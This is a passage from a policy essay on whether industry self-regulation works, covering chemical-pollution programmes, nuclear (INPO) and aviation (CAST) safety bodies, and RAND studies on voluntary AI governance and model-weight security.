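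A 2007 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, attributes some of the reductions in the 33/50 chemicals to the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. The article also mentions a study that excluded two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that participation in the programme led to higher emissions.

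The same article describes a similar case in Germany, where industry associations promised in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. They had met most of their commitments by 2000. But in the cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to check, fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate under the promise as it had over the previous two decades.

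The apparent effect of 33/50 depends on the comparison used, according to figures in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). The table shows how much releases of the programme's chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995.

| Comparison | Fall among participants | Fall among non-participants | Apparent effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
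| Participating companies, before and after | 41.8% | None used | 41.8 |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| Publicly traded companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |

Subtracting the fall among companies that stayed out reduces the naive estimate from 41.8 points to 11.4. Among publicly traded companies, of which 197 joined and 171 did not, the advantage disappears. These companies probably resemble one another more than those on the full list do, which makes the comparison fairer. But it leaves out private companies, so it cannot show whether the programme influenced them.

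Vidovic and Khanna then compared plants owned by the 197 publicly traded companies that had joined. The 126 plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA cut releases by 46.3%, and the other 1,908 cut them by 42.8%. Vidovic and Khanna adjusted for each plant's earlier emissions, its exposure to air pollution law, the politics and income of the surrounding area, and how likely the plant was to commit. After these adjustments, they found no association between a plant's participation and the decline in its releases.

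All the plants in this test belonged to companies that had joined, so comparing a company's plants with each other would miss the benefit if joining led the company to clean up all of them. The 2007 study avoids this problem because it looked at whole companies, and it also found no effect.

Other economists, including Bi and Khanna (2012) in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, still credit the programme with real cuts. In a 2009 analysis, they compared participating plants with all other eligible plants, including those whose parent companies had stayed out, and found a statistically significant decline. That approach can detect a company-wide clean-up, but it also has to correct for differences between the companies that chose to join and those that did not. Harrison's earlier calculation, which put the programme's contribution at no more than 11% of national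 releases, is consistent with a modest effect or none.

### Energy agreements with and without a penalty

Companies that ignored Responsible Care or 33/50 risked only their reputations. Denmark and Britain included financial incentives in their voluntary energy agreements, while the EPA's Climate Wise programme did not. The case studies in Resources cover all three.

Climate Wise, a voluntary EPA programme, ran from 1993 until the agency merged it into another programme around 2000. Companies estimated their greenhouse gas emissions, chose their own measures and reported on progress, and the EPA offered free technical advice. Compared with similar companies outside the programme, participants used about the same amount of fuel and slightly more electricity, possibly because they switched some equipment from fuel to electricity, which lowers a company's direct emissions. After two years, these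 small differences were indistinguishable from zero.

Denmark introduced its agreements in 1996 alongside a tax on carbon dioxide. An energy-intensive company could recover almost all of the tax by signing. In return, it had to complete a verified energy audit and, within three years, carry out every energy-saving measure that met a set payback standard. A company that failed to do this had to repay the whole rebate. Evaluations found reductions of 2% to 8%, although the highest estimate came from a study of only a few companies. Most of the savings came in the early years.

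Britain's Climate Change Agreements, which began in 2001, accompanied a tax on business energy use. Companies that agreed to targets and met them paid a lower rate. The agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all of those eligible. These sites produced almost 44% of British industry's emissions. In the first two years, emissions were well below the targets.

The apparent success in Britain may be due to easy targets. Companies that missed their targets could buy emission rights from companies that beat theirs. If the targets had been demanding, many companies would have needed to buy and the price would have risen, but companies traded little and the price stayed low. The Resources article concludes that the agreements were only modestly effective in getting companies to do more than they would have done anyway.

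Financial incentives seem to have done more to attract companies than to change what each one did. According to Resources, the energy programmes it covers all had effects below 10%, and typically closer to 5%, with or without strong incentives. But as Coglianese and Nash point out, the overall benefit depends on participation as well as the average change per participant. If each participant cuts its emissions by 5%, the industry's total falls by 2.2% when participants account for 44% of its emissions, but by only 0.2% when they account for 4%.

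Even if an agreement saved energy, another policy might have saved more. A Danish company that received a full rebate no longer had to pay the tax, and the tax alone might have led it to save energy. Compared with a tax without rebates, the Danish scheme could have saved less than the estimated 2% to 8%, or even led to higher energy use.

### How far do these results apply to AI?

All these evaluations needed a common unit of harm or energy use, and researchers do not fully agree on one even for toxic chemicals. When King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with two alternatives, the correlations were only 0.43 and 0.13, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Their findings held with the alternative that differed most. AI researchers have no accepted way to add up the dangers of one model that helps with hacking and another that helps with biological weapons. They also cannot count how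 many attacks a model prevents by refusing dangerous requests, though they can count how often it refuses.

An evaluator of AI promises would also have few companies to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that when an industry has only a few large companies, almost all of them typically adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Frontier AI is close to this situation. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 companies, while only six signed the 2026 accord with the White House. With so few, researchers could not do the kind of statistical analysis they applied to Responsible Care, even if they had a good measure of danger.

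Voluntary programmes are harder to evaluate when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. King and Lenox decided against judging companies by their accidents because accidents were too rare to be informative about any one company. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study accidents only by combining 14 years of records from nearly 3,000 plants. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and such a record would become useful only after many people had been hurt.

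We therefore can't learn much about AI from the size of the effects, but some of the reasons for failure probably apply to AI too. Brouhle and colleagues report the criticism that companies allowed to set their own goals are unlikely to choose difficult ones. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they too can choose easy goals. An auditor who confirms only that an AI company has a process for assessing risk could leave the same gap that certification left in Responsible Care. As with 33/50, a pledge could also get credit for improvements that were already under way.

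Secrecy is likely to make weak promises less effective. Responsible Care did not reduce chemical plants' reported emissions on average, even though anyone could look them up. There is less reason to expect a similar programme to improve safety tests that a company runs in private.

The fall in chemical accidents is a more encouraging precedent, especially for risks that would hurt the AI company itself, such as the theft of its models, but it is a weaker guide to harms that fall mainly on other people. Outsiders can also check some AI promises. They can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and often whether it has released a model it promised to withhold. For promises like these, the company's own record is better evidence than an analogy with pollution.

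## Did self-regulation make nuclear power and aviation safer?

Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents at chemical plants, though it did not cut pollution. Two other American industries have gone further in regulating themselves to prevent accidents. Nuclear companies inspect one another's reactors, and airlines pool reports of their own mistakes. Both industries' safety records improved greatly, but a powerful federal regulator oversaw each industry throughout.

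### How nuclear companies inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is voluntary, but every company licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged ever since. INPO had 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues, according to its own January 2025 account, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in a report under an international safety treaty.

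INPO sets standards that often go beyond federal rules, and its teams visit each plant about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 specialists examine everything from maintenance and fire protection to the plant's leadership. They also watch operators respond to simulated emergencies. Some of these specialists help run plants for other nuclear companies, so they can recognise when a plant is badly run. Those companies expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

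The team then scores the plant from 1, for exemplary performance, to 5, which means that the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced, according to the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The company's chief executive hears the results in person, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes this feedback as "sometimes painful".

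Chief executives also sit on INPO's board, and all of them attend their annual conference, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to their involvement and to tough, private reviews, rather than to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment.

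If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company. It had never done so as of 2022, but a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. Evaluations also affect how much members in good standing pay for insurance, because INPO gives its reports to the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

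The NRC separately checks whether plants obey the law. If INPO finds a violation, it tells the company first, and if the company does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also relies on INPO for operating data and much of the oversight of training. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

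INPO keeps its evaluations confidential and expects members not to use them in lawsuits, because it believes plant staff will speak frankly only in private. It therefore uses two of the three "swords" that Potoski and Prakash describe, audits and sanctions, but not public disclosure. But this means outsiders cannot check whether INPO's scores are fair or whether low-scoring plants improve.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

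In the year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010, they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, and at the end of 2024 the median plant scored above 93% on a similar measure. INPO also reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since.

Running time measures reliability better than it measures safety. A plant with failing equipment shuts down more often, so running time and safety are related, but a company could keep a reactor running by postponing repairs. Recent results are also weaker than the long-term trend. Sudden reactor shutdowns (scrams) increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of consequential equipment and operating failures from its 2021 level, but says this is "proving to be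 challenging".

Because every company joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. Companies also had good commercial reasons to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the plants' own teams "the bulk of the credit" for the industry's progress and also mentions other industry bodies.

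Tighter regulation after Three Mile Island may also explain the improvement. But POGO, a watchdog group, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry during the 1980s and quotes a commissioner who made a similar complaint in 1985. If the NRC was as weak as POGO says, regulation explains less of the improvement.

Camacho also cites 1998 modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns. This is more direct evidence than the trend, although any such model depends on an estimate of how plants would have performed without INPO.

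INPO's own success stories are harder to interpret. In 2016, it noticed an increase in events caused by operators' mistakes in basic tasks. It made more than 20 special visits over the next two years, and in 2018 there were fewer such events. But the number might have fallen without the visits. If reactors had an average of 10 of these events a year, and chance alone moved the number between 6 and 14, a year with 14 would probably be followed by a year with fewer, even if INPO's visits achieved nothing.

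INPO probably made nuclear power safer, because expert inspectors visited every plant regularly and companies had financial reasons to listen to them. The evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### How airlines share their mistakes

In 1997, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST's overview lists Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions among the industry members. CAST uses safety data to identify risks and develop remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. By 2018, its members had adopted more than 100 safety measures, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

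CAST wanted to find dangers before they caused crashes, so it needed data on smaller incidents. Much of this data comes from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which began around 2008. Ten years later, its participants included 46 scheduled airlines, 63 corporate operators and five manufacturers. The operators that supplied data accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations.

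Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and air traffic controllers can report problems voluntarily. In 2017, for example, an airline crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway instead of a runway at an airport without a control tower. Investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. Officials could then deal with the hazard before it misled another crew.

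People who report honest mistakes can expect the FAA to respond with training or better procedures instead of punishment. This does not cover intentional recklessness, flagrant violations or a refusal to help fix the problem. Reporting can also bring closer scrutiny. If an airline reports that its pilots accidentally flew into restricted airspace, FAA inspectors will look harder at its training.

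Shared data can also reveal problems with earlier safety measures. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that pilots thought some of these warnings were wrong and were becoming less sensitive to them. Analysts identified what triggered the unnecessary warnings, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of the problem fell.

CAST is closer to co-regulation than to pure self-regulation. FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks CAST identifies, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not. The FAA also required every scheduled airline to have a formal system for finding and managing hazards by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline.

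### What made flying safer?

CAST originally aimed to cut the fatal accident rate in American commercial aviation by 80% by 2007. The FAA reports that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Congratulates CAST/ASIAS for Receiving Aviation Week Award* (2018) treats the goal as exceeded. The goal and the result use slightly different measures and end dates. These differences matter more than they would for pollution, because one crash can change the figures.

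The FAA credits the reduction jointly to CAST, new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Ground-warning systems show why these causes are hard to separate. The systems helped to nearly eliminate crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Manufacturers developed the technology, federal rules made it compulsory, and CAST's work on false warnings made it more useful. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before 1997.

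CAST's second target was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. According to FlightGlobal, this meant going from one chance of death in 113 million flights to one in 225 million. If passengers take 900 million flights a year, the target allows an average of four deaths a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner, as many deaths as the target would allow in 16 years. Because a single crash can change the figures this much, they are weak evidence of whether CAST works.

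Examples like the taxiway landing, where investigators can trace how a report exposed a hazard, are stronger evidence for sharing incident data. They show that reporting can prevent accidents, but not how many it has prevented.

### The successes and the less famous cases

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, uses nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. It is based on regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. The study draws four lessons from each industry and turns them into five recommendations for groups of AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

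Simpson and colleagues conclude that industry groups were key to making nuclear power and aviation safer. They argue that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks without overburdening the companies. This fits the evidence from INPO and CAST, which both depend on industry insiders.

But the researchers chose two industries where they believed self-regulatory groups had succeeded. That is a sensible way to study how self-regulation can succeed, but not how often it does. If ten industries set up similar groups and eight of the groups fail, a study of the other two will still find useful lessons.

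Studying only successes also makes it hard to tell which features mattered. In a presentation at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, former INPO head James Ellis gave five reasons for its success: chief executives' involvement, a focus on nuclear safety alone, industry support, accountability and independence. Responsible Care also had industry support and, later, independent auditors, but certification made no detectable difference. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO grades plants' performance and shares its findings with the insurer. These features may matter more, but comparing two programmes cannot prove it.

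Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* considered 20 possible examples and examined six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. The two most successful were the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and an effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Szilard could contact many of the leading scientists personally, and the National Academy of Sciences later worked with journals to withhold sensitive papers.

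Self-governance failed in nanotechnology, where Loke found little that made the risks seem real. It also failed among researchers in synthetic biology, who design new biological systems. The threat of regulation had put some pressure on them, but no journal or large customer could insist on safer conduct.

Companies that make DNA to order faced more pressure from customers. They could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus, so large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to screen their orders and customers. Four suppliers controlled 80% of the market, which made coordination easier. Government involvement does not always make a voluntary scheme stricter. After the industry agreed on standards, the US health department issued its own document, which Loke considers weaker than either private standard.

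Loke spent only an hour or two on the initial review of each example, calls the ratings highly subjective, and warns that many of the six cases come from biotechnology. The cases are therefore better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Szilard's group succeeded without the threat of regulation, which shows that the threat is not always necessary. But the physicists had a stronger motive than most companies will have, since they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

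### How similar is AI?

Nuclear companies have an unusually strong reason to inspect one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear liability law, they must all contribute if an accident causes more damage than the responsible company's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this "a suicide pact" and argues that it led the industry to create INPO.

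Suppose, to simplify, that an accident causes $10 billion of damage beyond the company's own insurance and 20 companies, including the responsible one, share the cost equally. The responsible company pays $500 million, and the other 19 pay $9.5 billion between them. Sharing the cost could make that company less careful, because others pay most of it. But it also gives the others a strong reason to prevent the accident, and INPO gives them a way to do it.

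Public opinion adds to this shared risk. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power. AI companies share some of this risk, since a catastrophe caused by one could lead to strict rules for all. But competitors could gain from a smaller accident if customers switched to them. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson arrangement. Legislators could create one, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research on adapting nuclear liability law, including compulsory insurance, to AI catastrophes.

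Self-regulation should be easier with so few frontier developers, but each company that stays out also matters more. According to an article in Lawfare, xAI was the only major developer outside the Forum. The article also says the Forum lacks the legal authority, mandatory membership and government oversight that supporters of a new AI standards body want that body to have.

Competition may make AI companies less willing to share information. Nuclear companies compete with one another only in some areas, so telling another company about a faulty valve usually does them little harm. AI companies compete for many of the same customers, and a report about a dangerous model might reveal how the company built it. Airlines are an encouraging precedent, because they also compete but share data under confidentiality rules.

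Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. INPO's inspectors usually find the same reactor when they return after two years, but an inspector returning to an AI company after that long would find new models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that rapid changes in capability make testing before release "a moving target".

INPO is now struggling to adapt to new companies and technology. It developed its methods for large conventional reactors, but many start-ups are building smaller ones with different designs. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's approach.

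By 4 July, four privately developed reactors in the pilot had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. They used a route that avoids the usual multi-year NRC review, according to TRTR (2026), an organisation for research and training reactors. Later that month, one advanced reactor company did become an operating member of INPO, according to TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026). AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the utilities that founded INPO after a shared disaster.

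Nuclear companies and airlines also largely agree on what counts as a failure. An emergency reactor shutdown or a landing on a taxiway is clearly a problem, even if nobody gets hurt. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft fit to fly. But AI companies could share reports of specific events, such as the theft of a model or an AI system that bypassed its restrictions, without first agreeing on what to measure. Ortega, who co-wrote the Oxford study, has examined nuclear and aviation reporting systems as models for reporting AI accidents and near misses.

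The regulator's power is harder to replace. INPO's members know that the NRC will find out about legal violations they fail to report. The FAA can revoke an airline's permission to operate, so its promise not to punish honest mistakes is valuable to airlines. An AI company has less to gain from such a promise when no federal agency can revoke its permission to develop models.

Successful self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Nieh has defended plans to reduce NRC inspections by arguing that the nuclear industry's safety culture is extremely robust. If fear of the NRC helped create that culture, fewer inspections may weaken it. Governments would run a similar risk if they treated a few years of good conduct by AI companies as a reason not to build the expertise and legal powers to oversee them.

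## What has RAND found about voluntary AI governance?

The research institute RAND has published several studies on AI governance since 2022, drawing on historical cases, interviews, expert surveys and crisis games. None compared AI companies that adopted a voluntary rule with similar companies that did not. The studies therefore help explain how voluntary governance might succeed or fail, but not how often it succeeds.

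### Labels, codes and company culture

In 2022, RAND Europe studied schemes meant to show that AI products are safe and ethical. It prepared the study for Microsoft but kept full editorial control. The researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and ran a crowdsourcing exercise with experts.

RAND researchers found two main kinds of scheme. Labels and certificates show buyers that a product meets set criteria, generally after an audit. Codes of conduct list principles that organisations should follow when they develop or buy AI. For example, a label on a hiring tool could mean that an auditor had tested it for racial bias, whereas a code might include only a statement that the developer values fairness.

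Many of the schemes were not yet widely accepted. The cost of an assessment could put off small businesses, and RAND Europe warned that too many competing schemes could reduce trust. If one of five labels has lax criteria, a careless developer can choose it, and buyers who can't tell the labels apart have little reason to trust any of them. The researchers recommended involving independent, reputable organisations and tracking each scheme's results over time. Their methods allowed them to learn what people hoped labels would achieve, but not whether labelled products were safer.

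*Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meeting in Washington that RAND sponsored with EqualAI, a nonprofit organisation. People from several industries discussed how to measure whether their AI governance was working. They were unsure how rigorous outside evaluations of models were, and said that conflicting goals within companies discourage them from investing in good processes.

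If a company rewards its product managers for launching on time but rewards nobody for finding faults, the managers have reason to cut testing short, even if the chief executive sincerely promised to test thoroughly. The condition described earlier for keeping a promise misses this kind of failure because it treats a company as a single decision-maker. But the meeting is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because companies that send people to discuss AI governance probably take it more seriously than most.

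### Which technologies suit voluntary rules?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) examined how governments, companies and scientists handled nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people wanted to copy parts of them for AI. For instance, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. The first four rows of the table give Vermeer's ratings, and the last row summarises how people governed each technology.

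| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main form of governance | Treaties and state control | Private standards bodies | Export controls | Scientists' own limits, then official guidelines |

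Private companies had little say over nuclear weapons. Governments took charge of them because the danger was obvious and they could monitor bomb materials, missiles and test explosions. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them.

The Internet is the best case for private governance. The US government paid for the early research and then left technical standards to groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members shared a culture of open collaboration. But a private body's aims may differ from the government's. For example, the task force once refused a US request to change its protocols to give officials lawful access to communications.

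Vermeer's definition of failure favours the Internet because it covers only bad outcomes that result from a breach of existing controls. The early Internet had few safety controls to breach, so harm caused by a weakness in its original design would not count.

### Asilomar and a later pause that failed

Voluntary restraint has both succeeded and failed in genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe could spread and cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped their experiments. A committee of scientists then asked colleagues around the world to pause certain kinds of work until they understood the hazards better.

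In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also took part. They agreed that the research could resume under specific restrictions, and US government guidelines reflected those restrictions that year. Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped organise the meeting, later wrote that scientists had "universally observed" the pause.

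The researchers had good reasons to comply. They formed a small community, the pause was temporary, and they mostly had to agree on technical questions of safety. Each also lost little ground to rivals, because the rivals had stopped too. The pause succeeded in getting researchers to comply, but nobody knows how many accidents it prevented, because nobody knows how dangerous the experiments would have been.

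A later effort went worse. By 2013, scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise gene-editing tool that made it possible to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Scientists soon called for a pause on such editing, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. The scientist had broken Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

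Vermeer points out that this debate involved more people, larger commercial interests and ethical questions that were harder to settle than technical ones. AI developers face similar difficulties. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause on training the largest AI models, but Vermeer says that even many of the people who wrote or signed it promptly ignored it.

### The encryption dispute

The history of encryption shows that binding rules can fail too. Until the 1970s, few people outside the US government had much use for encryption. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange private messages without first sharing a secret key, and businesses began to need secure communications.

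The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad. It tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research and warned a professional society that a symposium on the subject would violate arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

In 1979, the NSA changed its approach and tried talking to its critics. Officials and academics came to agree that the government had a legitimate reason to review some research, and they agreed on limits to that review. Vermeer credits this agreement for the early success of encryption governance.

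Banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption, but export rules stopped American companies from selling their strongest products abroad. Some companies lost customers to foreign competitors, while determined users obtained strong encryption anyway. After a critical report from the National Academies in 1996, court cases and new legislation weakened the controls, and the government abandoned most of them within a few years. The rules had also led engineers to build a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding flaws connected with that practice.

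Governments that try to control AI models could run into the same problem, because a trained model is a file that people can copy. Governments can more easily track the specialised chips that developers use to train the largest models. Vermeer warns that even tracking chips may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Vermeer therefore recommends choosing an approach based on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies. If dangerous AI becomes easy to build, Vermeer prefers partnerships between researchers and trusted public bodies, as in genetic engineering.

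The last of these is the least reassuring, because a partnership needs broad agreement and a single dissenter can still do great harm. Vermeer also studied only four technologies, which differ in many ways, so the cases can't show which features determined the outcomes. But they are evidence against a general rule that either voluntary or compulsory governance works better.

### Can companies vouch for their own security?

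*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how to make AI developers protect their models better. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave companies some of the lowest scores on their promise to protect these weights.

Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent theft of their models, and leading developers have the money and expertise to do it. Several have published security policies. But defending against a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A developer may also hesitate to spend heavily on security if it thinks its competitors are spending less. Strict rules, however, could keep small companies out of the market or help foreign competitors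 that don't have to follow them.

To find out what has worked elsewhere, the researchers studied seven American security regimes in industries such as electricity, health care and chemicals. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI developers.

Electricity provides the clearest example of a voluntary scheme that became compulsory. Power companies share electricity in times of high demand, so one company's poor maintenance can cut off its neighbours' customers. A failure in Ontario in 1965 left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The industry then set up a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to run voluntary standards.

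Some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them. It asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. NERC knew the industry well, so its judgement that voluntary standards were not enough carries weight. However, Mitch and colleagues do not estimate how much more reliable the grid became after 2005. A 2019 government review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still omitted some recognised best practices.

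In two other cases, the US government relied on companies to assess their own compliance, and audits later found violations. American health care providers must protect patients' records, but regulators at first relied mainly on the providers' own assessments. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The Department of Defense let contractors confirm for themselves that they met its cybersecurity rules. Audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

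Some of these organisations fell short even though they had legal or contractual duties. An AI company's unverified promise carries no such duty, so it probably deserves less trust. But outside checks can also fail. Some automated scanners that check whether businesses protect payment card data missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious security problems received certificates.

The card standard is still an encouraging precedent for AI, because the industry created it without waiting for a law. A shop that wants to accept cards can't easily ignore the companies that run the card networks. Mitch and colleagues are inconsistent about how much enforcement depends on the state. They describe the card industry as enforcing its own standard, but later say that enforcement relies on powers authorised by government. The state's role matters for AI because no industry body has similar power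 over AI developers.

### Four ways to secure AI models

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design four options for AI. The table shows how they rated each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required by law | High | High | Low |
| Standards for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
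| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Joining an industry certification body is voluntary, but members must pass outside audits and can lose their certificates. Developers might follow rules they helped write more willingly than rules a government imposed. But the body might keep its standards low to attract members. It would also have to publicise violations, which could scare companies away.

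Under self-regulation, each developer would choose its own security measures. Government could still share intelligence about attackers, test developers' defences and help them vet staff. The researchers expect this help to improve security only in some areas and only at companies that cooperate.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data to conclude firmly which kind of regime produces the best security. They leave policymakers to choose among the options, since someone who expects AI to cause catastrophes may accept costs that someone less worried would not.

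Fines alone might not deter a determined company, even under their strictest option. They suggest penalties for the worst security violations that start at $10 million and grow each day, with total fines capped at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would then pay at most $200 million. In the earlier example of a six-month halt, the company would have needed to lose another $480 million before keeping its promise made financial sense. The proposed regulator's power to suspend training or deployment would probably worry such a company more.

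### What Cibralic and colleagues propose

Cibralic and colleagues start from the view that governments alone probably can't manage the risks of advanced AI in time. In a June 2026 study, which they describe as early findings, they examined what businesses and civil society could do under existing laws and market conditions. They reviewed literature, interviewed practitioners and observed five tabletop exercises, in which people act out their responses to an imagined crisis. From this work, they identified three roles for businesses and civil society.

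The first role, for companies that build or use AI, is to manage the risks in their own work. Cibralic and colleagues set different minimum baselines for different companies:

- Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could set up a separate team for AI risk and formal routes for raising concerns. They could also write safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.
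- Smaller companies that use AI could start by making a named executive responsible and listing everything they use AI for. They could then sort those uses by risk and make sure a person can override the system when it affects important decisions.

These measures could help with the conflicting goals that Yeung and colleagues describe. Suppose an engineer discovers shortly before a launch that a model gives useful advice on attacking power stations. A formal reporting route would take the warning to a separate risk team, when the engineer might otherwise have to tell a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. But the team will make little difference unless it can delay the launch or take the problem to someone who can.

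The second role is to reward safety through markets. Large customers, investors, insurers and industry groups could include safety in their buying rules, investment checks and audits. The third role is to help society cope with rapid change. For example, employers and unions could plan for job losses and retraining, while community organisations could prepare for local disruption and give people reliable information about AI. Retraining may be valuable, but it does little to make developers keep their promises about testing.

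*Beyond Regulation*, an unsigned commentary from the Institute for Sustainable Development, appears to respond to the study. It argues that the study relies too heavily on voluntary governance and on companies that use AI. It compares this to giving car buyers instructions for making their own seatbelts, and says developers should be liable for faults in their models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cibralic and colleagues ask more of frontier developers than of small users. The commentary's point about self-interest is stronger, because a developer that skips even the minimum baseline faces no automatic penalty. Whether a developer follows the baseline may therefore depend on the customers, investors and insurers in the second role.

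### How much pressure could customers and investors apply?

A large customer can make a voluntary promise a condition of its contract. In the example of the six-month halt, customers could give the company the missing $480 million incentive to keep its promise if they brought it that much profit and were willing to leave after a breach.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to businesses adopting AI. A developer that gave buyers reliable evidence of safety might therefore attract more customers.

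But business customers, like consumers, have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect strangers. They may also need a product too much to refuse it. Mitch and colleagues report that when the US government's approval process for cloud services became slow, some federal agencies used unapproved services.

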